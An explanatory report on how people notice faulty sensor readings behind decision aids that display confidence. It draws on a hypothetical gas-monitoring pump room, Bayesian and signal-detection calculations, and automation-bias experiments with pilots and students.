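# How People Detect Faulty Sensor Inputs to Decision Aids That Display Their Own Confidence

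## How a faulty sensor reaches the person using a decision aid

A decision aid takes in data and gives a person a recommendation, a diagnosis or an alert, but leaves the decision to the person. Examples include prescribing software that warns a doctor about a dose and a gas monitor that sounds an alarm for bad air. Many aids depend on sensors, and some show a probability beside each recommendation, called the aid's displayed confidence. Displayed confidence applies to a single recommendation, while reliability is how often the aid is right over many cases. An aid with a reliability of 95% may therefore show 99% confidence in one case and 60% in the next.

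When a sensor fails, the aid can apply its rule correctly to a wrong number. The recommendation is then wrong, but the displayed confidence may still be high. Checking how the aid applied its rule won't reveal the error, so the user has to find it another way.

### From the gas to the decision

In a hypothetical pump room, three wall sensors measure hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that sometimes collects there. A decision aid outside the door averages their readings, compares the average with a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm), and shows a maintenance worker "Enter" or "Do not enter", with the probability that the recommendation is right. On an ordinary morning, the sensors read 2, 3 and 2 ppm, the display shows "Enter, over 99%", and the worker goes in.

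Several steps lie between the gas and that display. Each sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, electronics turn the signal into a number, a network carries the number to the aid, and the aid combines the three numbers. Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira (2017), in *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks*, trace the same path in systems that monitor rivers and lakes, and find that faults can occur in both the sensor and the network behind it. The sensor report is the value or category that arrives at the aid. The worker may never see this report, because some aids show only a recommendation. Others also show the data or reasoning behind it, which researchers call transparency.

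*Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* (Choi and Lee, 2020) reports that a nuclear power plant has more than 10,000 sensors and detectors. The plant's control systems turn their signals into the values and alarms that operators see. After an emergency shutdown, operators have a recommended 15 minutes to diagnose the accident, and their diagnosis determines which response procedure they follow. A rise in radiation in the secondary cooling system, for example, strongly suggests a ruptured steam generator tube, so a fault in that one sensor can lead a competent crew to follow the wrong procedure.

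### What sensor faults look like

A sensor fault is a failure that makes a sensor's report misleading. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but sending incorrect data. Jesus and colleagues sort faults by the shape of the output, whatever the cause. The table applies their list to one pump-room sensor and adds attenuation, from *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), and delay, from Choi and Lee.

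| Fault | Effect on the sensor report | Display while the gas rises from 2 to 12 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The report freezes | 2 throughout |
| Constant offset | The report misses the truth by a fixed amount | A rise that ends at 7, say |
| Drift | The error grows with time | A rise that ends at 11 this month and at 8 some months later |
| Attenuation | The report is a fraction of the truth | A rise that ends at 5 |
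| Trimming | The report is right only within a certain range | A rise that stops at 8 |
| Noise | Random error swamps the value | Figures that jump about between 4 and 20 |
| Outliers or spikes | Single readings go astray | A normal rise with one reading of 90 |
| Lost signal | No report arrives | A blank, an error message or the last value received |
| Delay | The report arrives late | A normal rise, some minutes behind the gas |

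Names for faults vary between authors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* uses "Drift" for a constant offset, which most others distinguish from a slowly growing error. For attenuation, it uses multiplying factors of 0.3 to 0.7, taken from aerospace work. In the pump room, such a factor would turn a dangerous 12 ppm into a reading between 3.6 and 8.4 ppm, which is under the limit.

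Specialists disagree about how easily a person can spot a stuck value. *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, a survey of agricultural sensors, describes it as easy to identify. Choi and Lee treat a sensor stuck at a constant value as one of the two hardest faults for operators, along with drift, because both can resemble normal behaviour, but they argue that a sensor stuck at zero stands out. They give this as their reason for choosing which faults to study, not as a result from tests on operators. Whether a stuck value stands out depends largely on what a healthy reading looks like. A reactor pressure of zero is obviously wrong, but a gas sensor should read zero in clean air. The worker at the pump room would see the same figure from a dead sensor as from a working one in clean air, and the dead sensor's reading would be correct until gas appeared.

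A lost signal can go unnoticed in the same way. Jesus and colleagues list estimating missing readings from past values as one remedy, but a display that does this shows a plausible number where a blank would have prompted the user to ask what was wrong.

OSHA's *Calibrating and Testing Direct-Reading Monitors* (2024), a bulletin from the US workplace-safety regulator, warns that all gas sensors drift over time, and that solvent vapour, knocks and extreme humidity also cause drift. An instrument may be damaged inside even if it looks undamaged.

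### What the worker can check

Suppose the room holds 12 ppm but the display shows "Enter". This can happen in three ways, which call for different checks.

Solvent vapour may have dulled all three sensors, so that they report 5, 4 and 5. The aid averages these correctly, finds the result under 10 and recommends entry. A worker who makes an input-output check, asking whether the recommendation follows from the displayed sensor reports, will find that it does, even though the reports and the recommendation are both wrong. Repeating this check more carefully will not reveal the error and may well reassure the worker. Only a cross-check, which compares a sensor report with another sensor, another instrument or direct observation, can expose the error. For example, a hand-held monitor that reads 12 would expose it.

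In another version, the sensors work and report 12, 12 and 13, but a technician has entered the limit into the aid as 100. The input-output check succeeds immediately if the display shows the reports and the worker knows the real limit. The check gets harder as the rule gets harder to work out mentally. Comparing an average with 10 is easy, but few people could redo a diagnosis based on twenty changing measurements. A hand-held monitor would show the worker that the room is dangerous, and because its reading would agree with the wall sensors, the worker would have reason to suspect the aid rather than the sensors.

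Finally, one sensor may be stuck at 0 while the other two correctly report 12. The average is 8, and the aid recommends entry. The recommendation follows from the aid's rule, so a narrow input-output check passes. The user can still notice the fault because the display shows that the reports disagree. Comparing them is a cross-check that needs no further instrument, but it would be impossible if the aid showed only the average. The disagreement does not identify the bad sensor, though. The two matching reports are a reason to suspect the 0, but gas can also be unevenly distributed in a room, and two sensors of the same make and age may share a defect.

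A cross-check is more useful when the second source is more independent of the first. Engineers distinguish hardware redundancy, in which several sensors measure the same thing, from analytical redundancy, in which a known relation between different quantities shows what a sensor should read. People can use analytical redundancy informally. If the pressure in a gas pipe is falling and the room sensors still show no gas, one of the instruments may be wrong. Direct observation also has limits, and OSHA warns workers not to rely solely on smell.

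The most reliable way to check a gas sensor is to expose it to gas of a known concentration. OSHA describes two such tests. In a bump test, the operator passes enough gas over the sensor to set off the alarms. This confirms that gas reaches the sensor and that the alarms work, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In a calibration check, the operator compares the reading with the concentration printed on the cylinder and typically accepts a difference of 10 to 20%. A sensor stuck at 0 would fail both tests. A sensor that shows 70% of the true value could pass the bump test, because strong test gas would still trigger its alarm, and fail the calibration check.

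### Why the displayed probability usually takes the sensors for granted

The "over 99%" in the pump room depends on an assumption about how sensors err. Suppose the designer assumed that each sensor misses the true concentration by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 ppm, and that the three errors are independent. The average of three readings then has a standard deviation of 2/√3, or about 1.2 ppm. Readings of 5, 4 and 5 put the average more than four standard deviations below the limit, so the calculated probability that the room is safe is over 99%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the sensors err only in this small, random way and leaves out the possibility that they are dulled.

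The same arithmetic turns readings of 0, 12 and 12 ppm into "Enter, 96%". Healthy sensors with errors of about 2 ppm would almost never differ by 12 ppm, but the formula uses only the average, which doesn't show how far apart the readings are.

In its guide to expressing uncertainty in measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) notes that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the stated uncertainty of a result, although it contributes to the error. A level of confidence is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

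A designer can include sensor failure in the model. Lascarides's University of Edinburgh lecture *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* describes a robot whose battery meter reads 5 (full) twenty times in a row and then 0. If the model makes a large meter error less likely than a sudden loss of charge, the calculation favours an empty battery, and a second 0 makes that conclusion almost certain. Allowing a 3% chance that the meter reads 0 on a full battery makes meter failure the better explanation of a single 0, but repeated 0s still lead to the wrong conclusion that the battery is empty. To handle lasting faults, the model needs a separate variable, "meter broken", that has a very small chance of becoming true and then stays true. A person who reads "99%" on a display cannot tell which of these models produced it.

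Aids that learn from examples have a related weakness. Their probabilities are usually judged by calibration, which here means how closely the stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration became markedly worse when the inputs differed from those the model had learned from. A broken sensor can cause such a difference. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to run several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This should help when a sensor suddenly reads 90, but probably not when it is frozen at 2, because 2 is the most common reading in the examples the models learned from.

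Even perfect calibration would not let the worker identify a wrong prediction from its displayed confidence. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that knowing that 70% of the predictions made at 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30% that will fail. Suppose the pump-room aid shows 99% on a thousand mornings and is wrong on ten of them, each time because of a dead sensor. The aid is perfectly calibrated, but the worker still sees 99% on the ten mornings when it is wrong.

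Some systems calculate a separate figure for the soundness of the sensors. Choi and Lee trained a neural network on simulated reactor accidents to output an index for each sensor, which is 1 for an exact reading and 0 once the error exceeds 10%. Such an index measures something different from displayed confidence, and a display could show both.

### Hits, false alarms and errors of trust

At the pump-room door, the aid has to detect gas and the worker has to detect a faulty sensor. Signal detection theory can describe both tasks. *Beyond detection rate* sets out a simple form of the theory, in which each case yields some amount of evidence on a single scale. Cases with a signal tend to yield more evidence than cases without one, but the two distributions overlap. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a chosen point.

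For the worker the signal is a sensor fault. Reporting a real fault is a hit and overlooking it is a miss; reporting a sound sensor as faulty is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. Suppose that 20 of a year's 200 entries involve a faulty sensor, and that the worker reports 12 of those 20 along with 18 of the 180 sound cases. The hit rate H is 60% and the false-alarm rate F is 10%. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the worker tells the two states apart:

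d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. The response criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the worker requires before answering "fault". It is about 0.5, and a positive value means the worker leans towards "no fault". If a supervisor urges more suspicion and c drops to 0 while sensitivity stays the same, the worker has about 78% hits and 22% false alarms. The worker then catches roughly four more faults a year and sends 22 more sound cases for a needless test, but is no better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

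The same measures apply to aids. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* compared two alarm systems for faulty products, whose signals were right 90% of the time (d′ of 2.6) and 70% of the time (d′ of 1.05). Designers can also move an aid's criterion. Lowering the pump-room limit from 10 to 5 ppm would reduce missed gas leaks but increase needless refusals. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* favours this trade in pill dispensing, where a false alarm is a minor disruption but a miss may lead to a dispensing error.

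Studies that report d′ differ in what they count as the signal. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a hit means correctly accepting the aid's recommended plan, not discovering an error. The measure also works poorly when faults are rare. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the same study replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that type. With only one sensor failure per participant, both corrections give 0.5, so a participant's d′ would be the same whether or not they caught the fault.

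Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can cause both commission and omission errors. A worker who enters on the aid's advice without checking the hand-held monitor on their belt, which reads 12 ppm, makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice. If gas builds up while the worker is inside and a stuck sensor keeps the alarm silent, staying despite the monitor's reading is an omission error, a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both errors among its participants, who missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly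 reduced prescribing errors, however, so ignoring the aid is not a solution.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. But a wrong decision alone is not evidence of automation bias. A worker with no other instrument to consult might read 5, 4 and 5 on the display, confirm that the average is under 10 and go in. This is also a commission error, but the worker did not neglect any available information.

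## What readings and a displayed probability can reveal in theory

Even a worker who used all the available information would miss some faulty sensors, because a set of readings contains only limited evidence about the instruments that produced it. Probability theory can quantify that limit by describing an ideal checker who knows how often sensors err and fail and combines the evidence without mistakes. Real people usually do worse than this ideal checker.

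### Three sensors and a dissenter

Suppose the three pump-room sensors report only "gas" or "clear". Each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the chance of gas before the sensors are read is 50%. That chance is unrealistic for a pump room, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

Under Bayes' rule, the checker multiplies the odds of gas by how often a report occurs with gas divided by how often it occurs without. A "gas" report occurs in 90% of cases with gas and 10% of cases without, so it multiplies the odds by 9. A "clear" report divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, two gas reports and one clear report give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, because the clear report cancels one of the gas reports. Three gas reports give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

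Those are the figures an aid would display if its designer had ignored sensor faults. If each sensor instead has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty sensor reports "gas" or "clear" at random, each sensor's overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* also treats an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, although its working instruments never err.

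| Reports | Displayed confidence | Confidence the reports justify | Chance that a sensor is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3% for each |
| Two against one | 90% | 88% | 19% for the dissenter, 5% for each of the others |

The displayed 90% is only slightly too high. The split is also weak evidence about which sensor has failed. A faulty sensor disagrees with both of the others about 39% of the time, because the other two agree in 79% of cases and its random report contradicts them in half of those. A sound sensor disagrees with both others 9% of the time. Such disagreement is therefore 4.4 times as common from a faulty sensor as from a sound one, which raises the chance that the disagreeing sensor is faulty from 5% to about 19%. Most splits come from ordinary noise. In about 70% of them, the disagreeing sensor is sound but has made one of its usual errors, and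 in about 12% it is sound and right while the other two are wrong.

A worker who always suspects the one sensor that disagrees with the other two thus has a hit rate of 39% and a false-alarm rate of 9% for each sensor, or a d′ of about 1.1. If the aid hides the readings and shows only its confidence, the worker has less information. The chance that at least one of the three sensors is faulty is 14% before the worker sees the display, 27% when it shows 90% and 8% when it shows 99.9%. A display of 90% is therefore only weak evidence of a fault, and 99.9% does little to rule one out, because in 40% of the cases with a faulty sensor the readings happen to agree and the display shows 99.9%.

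A record of past readings helps much more. If the same sensor is the only one that disagrees with the others on a second occasion, the chance that it is faulty reaches 50%, and on a third, 81%. These figures assume that a fault persists and that ordinary errors on different occasions are independent. A display that shows only the latest readings omits this evidence.

### Stuck sensors and shared faults

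Many real faults push a sensor's readings in one direction instead of making them random. If each sensor has a 5% chance of being stuck at "clear", and two sensors report clear while one reports gas, the aid still displays "clear, 90%", but the correct probability is only 81%. The sensor reporting gas can't be stuck at "clear", and each of the other two has an 11% chance of being stuck. A worker who habitually suspects the odd one out would therefore test the only sensor that can't have this fault.

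Faults that affect all the sensors at once distort high confidence figures more than individual faults do. If there are no individual faults but there is a 1% chance that solvent vapour holds all three sensors at "clear", three "clear" reports justify 98.5% confidence, not 99.9%. The chance of error rises from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 68, and the readings agree every time this fault occurs.

Agreement between readings is usually stronger evidence when they come from independent instruments, but Bovens and Hartmann found an exception. Suppose, in their model, that an instrument has a 95% chance of working and reports gas half the time if broken. Starting from equal odds, two "gas" reports from the same instrument justify 98.7% confidence that gas is present, while one report from each of two separate instruments justifies 99.9%. The order reverses when an instrument probably doesn't work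 but would rarely report gas if broken. With a 20% chance of working and a 10% chance of reporting gas if broken, two reports from the same instrument justify 96% confidence, against 92% for reports from separate ones, because the repeated report is evidence that the instrument works.

In their model, a second favourable report can also lower confidence in the hypothesis. This can happen when a single doubtful instrument, likely to give positive reports if broken, confirms two different predictions of the same hypothesis. The two positive reports are then mainly evidence that the instrument is broken.

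### One sensor

An aid with one sensor displays 90% after every report, although it is right 90% of the time with a working sensor and 50% of the time with a random one. The worker's estimate of the chance of a fault should stay at 5% after any reading, and d′ for detecting the fault is zero. Under these assumptions, even a long log of readings would not help, because a random sensor reports gas as often as a working one. If gas were rare, the log would help, because a random sensor would report gas far too often.

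The worker needs evidence from outside the aid, and telling a worker who has none to be more vigilant would not help. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) model this distinction with separate variables for what the person observes and what the automation's sensors acquire. They ask whether a person who has no independent source and acts on the system's indication should bear responsibility for the resulting harm.

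### When a check is worth its cost

An outside source takes time to consult. Checking pays when

chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking.

An older paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compared expected values based on how likely each is to err, the consequences of those errors and how common failures are. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines a "verification surplus" with the same structure, but also includes the burden of redoing the work and the chance that the person redoes it incorrectly.

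In a pump room, a wrong "Enter" can kill, so a five-minute check is worthwhile at almost any probability. The exact probability matters more when errors are serious but bearable. Suppose three similar sensors watch a tank for contamination and report "contaminated" or "clean". A wrong "clean" leads to 600 minutes of flushing, and a hand-held test takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of wrong recommendations. When the display shows "clean, 90%", a test saves 0.1 × 600 × 0.9 = 54 minutes on average. At 99.9% it saves less than a minute, so a worker who believes the display should skip it. But if the display ignores a 1% chance that a shared fault holds all three sensors at "clean", the true chance of error is 1.5% and the test saves 8 minutes, so a worker who reasons correctly from the displayed figure will skip a test that was worth doing.

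When the aid has combined bad readings correctly, an input-output check cannot catch the error, so it is not worth doing, however high the stakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should search AI-written drafts for errors. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and causes 600 minutes of trouble if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and checking for that long always leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI therefore saves the person time but doesn't improve the final work until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

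In this model, underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. A person who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of working time per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. This assumes errors are common enough that some checking would seem worthwhile even to someone who underestimates them. A person who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search process, but the direction of the effect does not. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not people. A reviewer with a tenfold underestimate checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than a correctly informed reviewer did, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewer missed none.

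A person could estimate the aid's real error rate by auditing past cases, but this takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that the aid is wrong in fewer than 0.85% of cases, an auditor needs 352 in a row without an error.

The person who checks for errors may not be the one who bears their consequences. In the running example of Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that gain. So a worker can rationally skip a check that the institution would want. A small difference in skill at detecting errors can also change behavior abruptly, so that one worker checks the AI's output and another accepts it unread.

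### How much a person and an aid can achieve together

If a worker has some evidence about the gas and the aid has some more, the pair should do better than either alone. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the upper bound:

d′combined = √(d′human² + d′aid²)

The bound follows from the best way of adding the evidence. Each source supplies a number whose average is higher when gas is present, and the checker weights each number by the sensitivity of its source. The average weighted sum is higher by d′human² + d′aid² when gas is present than when it is absent, and the sum's standard deviation is the square root of that figure. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the bound. *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* (O'Brien and Feldman) applies the same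 rule to four gauges with a d′ of 0.649 each, which together reach 1.298, twice the sensitivity of one.

An aid that shows only "gas" or "clear" discards part of its evidence, so the person and the aid together can't reach the bound. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result with such aids and fitted the formula √(d′human² + d′aid² − 0.3 d′human d′aid) to it.

| Person's d′ | Aid's d′ | Bound with graded evidence | Best result with a yes/no aid |
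|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 |

A displayed probability can preserve evidence that a yes/no answer discards. The gap between the last two columns is the theoretical gain from displaying the probability, which is modest, at about 8% for two equal partners.

The bound assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's errors, given the true state. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, show that an ideal group's performance depends on the number of detectors, their sensitivities, and the correlation among their observations. For two equally sensitive observers with correlation ρ, the combined d′ is d′√(2/(1 + ρ)), where d′ is each observer's sensitivity. If each has a d′ of 1, their combined d′ is 1.41 when ρ is 0, 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when ρ is 1.

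A worker who reads the same wall sensors as the aid is close to that last case, even when the sensors work properly. When vapour dulls the sensors, their readings no longer distinguish gas from clean air, so the sensitivity of both worker and aid falls towards zero. A bound calculated from their performance with working sensors no longer applies. The hand-held monitor keeps its sensitivity, which helps the worker as long as the aid's confident answer doesn't outweigh the monitor's reading.

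### A different criterion for each output

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) used signal detection theory to analyse people whom an automatic monitor alerts to trouble. The contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in the same year, addresses how much weight a person should give the aid's answer. The person keeps one response criterion for when the aid gives an alert and another for when it does not. An alert makes a real signal more likely, so the person should need less evidence of their own before answering "yes".

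Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, signals are present half the time, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The aid alerts in 79% of cases with a signal and 42% of cases without one. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and lower values mean the person says "yes" more readily. The person's best criterion is −0.69 without an aid, −1.32 after an alert, and 0.31 when the aid gives no alert.

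Without an aid, the person would detect 88% of real signals. When a working aid is silent, the same person should ideally report only 57% of the signals that are present. But if a stuck sensor has silenced the aid, its silence gives no information about whether a signal is present, and the criterion should return to −0.69. A person who doesn't know about the fault will keep the stricter criterion and miss 43% of signals instead of 12%. Some omission errors therefore come from reasonable trust in a false report.

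When an aid displays probabilities, the ideal worker uses a different criterion at each level of confidence. With the same costs as before and an excellent hand-held monitor, with a d′ of 4, an ideal worker who saw "clear, 99.9%" and believed it would require such strong evidence from the monitor that they would report only 70% of real gas. If the display allowed for the 1% chance of a shared fault and showed 98.5%, they would report 87%, because this small change in the displayed figure reduces the odds that there is no gas by a factor of eleven.

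Meyer and Kuchar varied how far a person shifts their decision criterion in response to an aid. They found that too large a shift towards a poor aid can make the person and aid together perform worse than the person alone, while too small a shift does little harm. With a dead sensor, any shift is too large. In the experiments they review, people mostly gave too little weight to good aids and too much to useless ones.

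### How much checking ability remains when a checker fails

A plant could add an automatic checker for faulty sensors, such as Choi and Lee's index. The people backing it up would then get less practice at finding faults, and the checker can also fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this arrangement for any specified error that people and an automatic checker look for together.

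Their model uses precision, which measures how tightly evidence clusters around the truth. Precision adds up across independent sources, and in suitable units the total equals d′². Evidence available without special training, human skill and the checker each contribute a share. The organisation fixes the false-alarm rate α, since otherwise people could catch every error by rejecting everything. The chance of missing an error is then

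miss probability = Φ(z(1 − α) − d′),

where Φ reverses z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion. More precision raises d′ and lowers the miss probability.

In the example, α is 5%, so z(1 − α) is 1.645. Basic evidence contributes 0.25 to d′², skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, so d′ is 2.99 and the miss probability is Φ(1.645 − 2.99) = Φ(−1.35), or 8.9%. People and the checker together detect 91.1% of errors. Without the checker, d′² falls to 2.71, d′ to 1.645 and detection to 50.0%.

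Those figures apply when everyone knows the checker isn't working. The same calculation gives lower detection rates when it fails without anyone knowing, because people go on giving its output the same weight when they would do better to ignore it. They detect about 23% of errors if the output becomes random noise with the usual spread, and about 9% if it freezes at a value typical of sound cases.

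Gan and Gan also let the organisation decide how much skill to maintain. The better the checker, the fewer errors extra skill prevents while the checker works, so a cost-conscious organisation pays for less practice. In their simulations, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with a much stronger checker detects 99.3% and 21.5%. The parameters are illustrative, and the result depends on skill and checker being substitutes, which is not true of every tool. But the result does not depend on complacency, because the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of errors.

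Retraining after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs. Accepting more false alarms improves detection immediately. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the strong checker, but it would also lead to many more needless tests.

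An organisation can measure these quantities by planting known errors among sound cases and testing people with and without the checker. If people gain less from the checker than its score on the same cases would predict, they may be relying on some of the same evidence as the checker, or they may be using it badly. A drop in the checker's score on fresh cases would reveal a silent failure. These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish 50% detection from 90% but too large to show a single period's loss of skill.

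## Experiments in which instruments contradict the aid

Since the early 1990s, researchers have planted known errors in decision aids to see who catches them. In the experiments below, the aid is wrong and the other instruments on the display are right, much as a hand-held monitor might read 12 ppm while the pump-room display shows "Enter". Careful cross-checking would expose these errors, so a lack of evidence can't explain the misses. Detection rates should be lower when a fault also affects the instruments a person would use to check the aid.

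### False fire warnings in the cockpit

In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots in a flight simulator an electronic checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. The electronic checklist sensed the aircraft's condition itself, which may have given pilots less reason to read the instruments.

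Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes another trial, in which pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators would show an engine fire. The warning system then displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. This was a mistake by the standard they gave in a questionnaire afterwards, when they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

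Participants' own reports are poor evidence of whether they looked at the other five indicators. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on scenarios of this kind and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A pilot who believes there was a fire may therefore sincerely report having seen signs of one.

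The same experiment tested whether pilots would check more if they had to answer for their performance. Imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether it was imposed, did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

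### Students with gauges they could trust

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students each completed eight short "flights" on a personal computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the matching button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked too late would see nothing wrong.

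Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, or 41%. Students without an aid failed to respond to 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. These were omission errors, and because both groups had the same gauges, the aid is the likely cause of the difference. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses in six leaves 59%.)

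Commission errors were more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. The unaided group had no wrong instructions to follow, so the two groups can't be compared directly on these errors. Skitka's totals allow a rough comparison across all twelve events where the aid failed, on which the unaided group averaged 11.8 correct responses and the aided group 5.6.

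The unaided group did much worse on the other 88 events, where it averaged 82% correct. The twelve test events may have been easier to notice, or the scoring more lenient. On the events that the aid missed, for example, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The gap between the groups is too large for this to fully explain, but 97% is probably too high an estimate of how well people monitor gauges unaided.

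Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of the wrong instructions. Suspicion may have protected these students, but catching the aid's errors could also have raised their estimates.

### A second person and a reminder to verify

Skitka's next experiment used the same task with 144 students, half as many flights and the same number of aid failures. Forty-eight students worked alone and the others worked in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped monitor the display while working through multiplication problems. Some students heard only that they could check the aid's instructions. Others heard that they must check them, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside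 every instruction.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and pairs would average about 0.6 misses instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment was large enough to detect that difference. The second person evidently did not act as an independent check, perhaps because each partner left the monitoring to the other or because the arithmetic kept the co-pilot busy.

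The order to verify and the on-screen reminder had no reliable effect either. Only the training about errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received it averaged 2.59 of these errors, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, even though the session began soon after the warning.

### When the disagreement is on the page

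The experiments so far leave open whether people overlook an instrument that contradicts the aid or see it and believe the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to look. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was.

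Students generally followed the more reliable source and split about evenly when the gauges and the computer were equally reliable. Individuals leaned one way or the other, but the group showed no preference for the computer. The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer).

In two more scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that all was well. In one scenario, 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating; in the other, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. The students again did not prefer the computer overall, but they favoured whichever source indicated that action was needed. In the reactor scenario, the averages correspond to choosing a shutdown a little over two-thirds of the time, whether it was the computer or the gauges that indicated the need for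 one.

This preference for action, which Skitka treats as a bias, may be a reasonable response to unequal harms. Suppose that overheating and normal operation are equally likely beforehand, that an 80% reliable computer reports overheating, and that 90% reliable gauges show nothing wrong. If their errors are independent, the odds of overheating are (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.9/0.1), or 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. Shutting down is still the better choice if a missed overheating is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and students who imagined a release of radioactivity could easily have thought it was.

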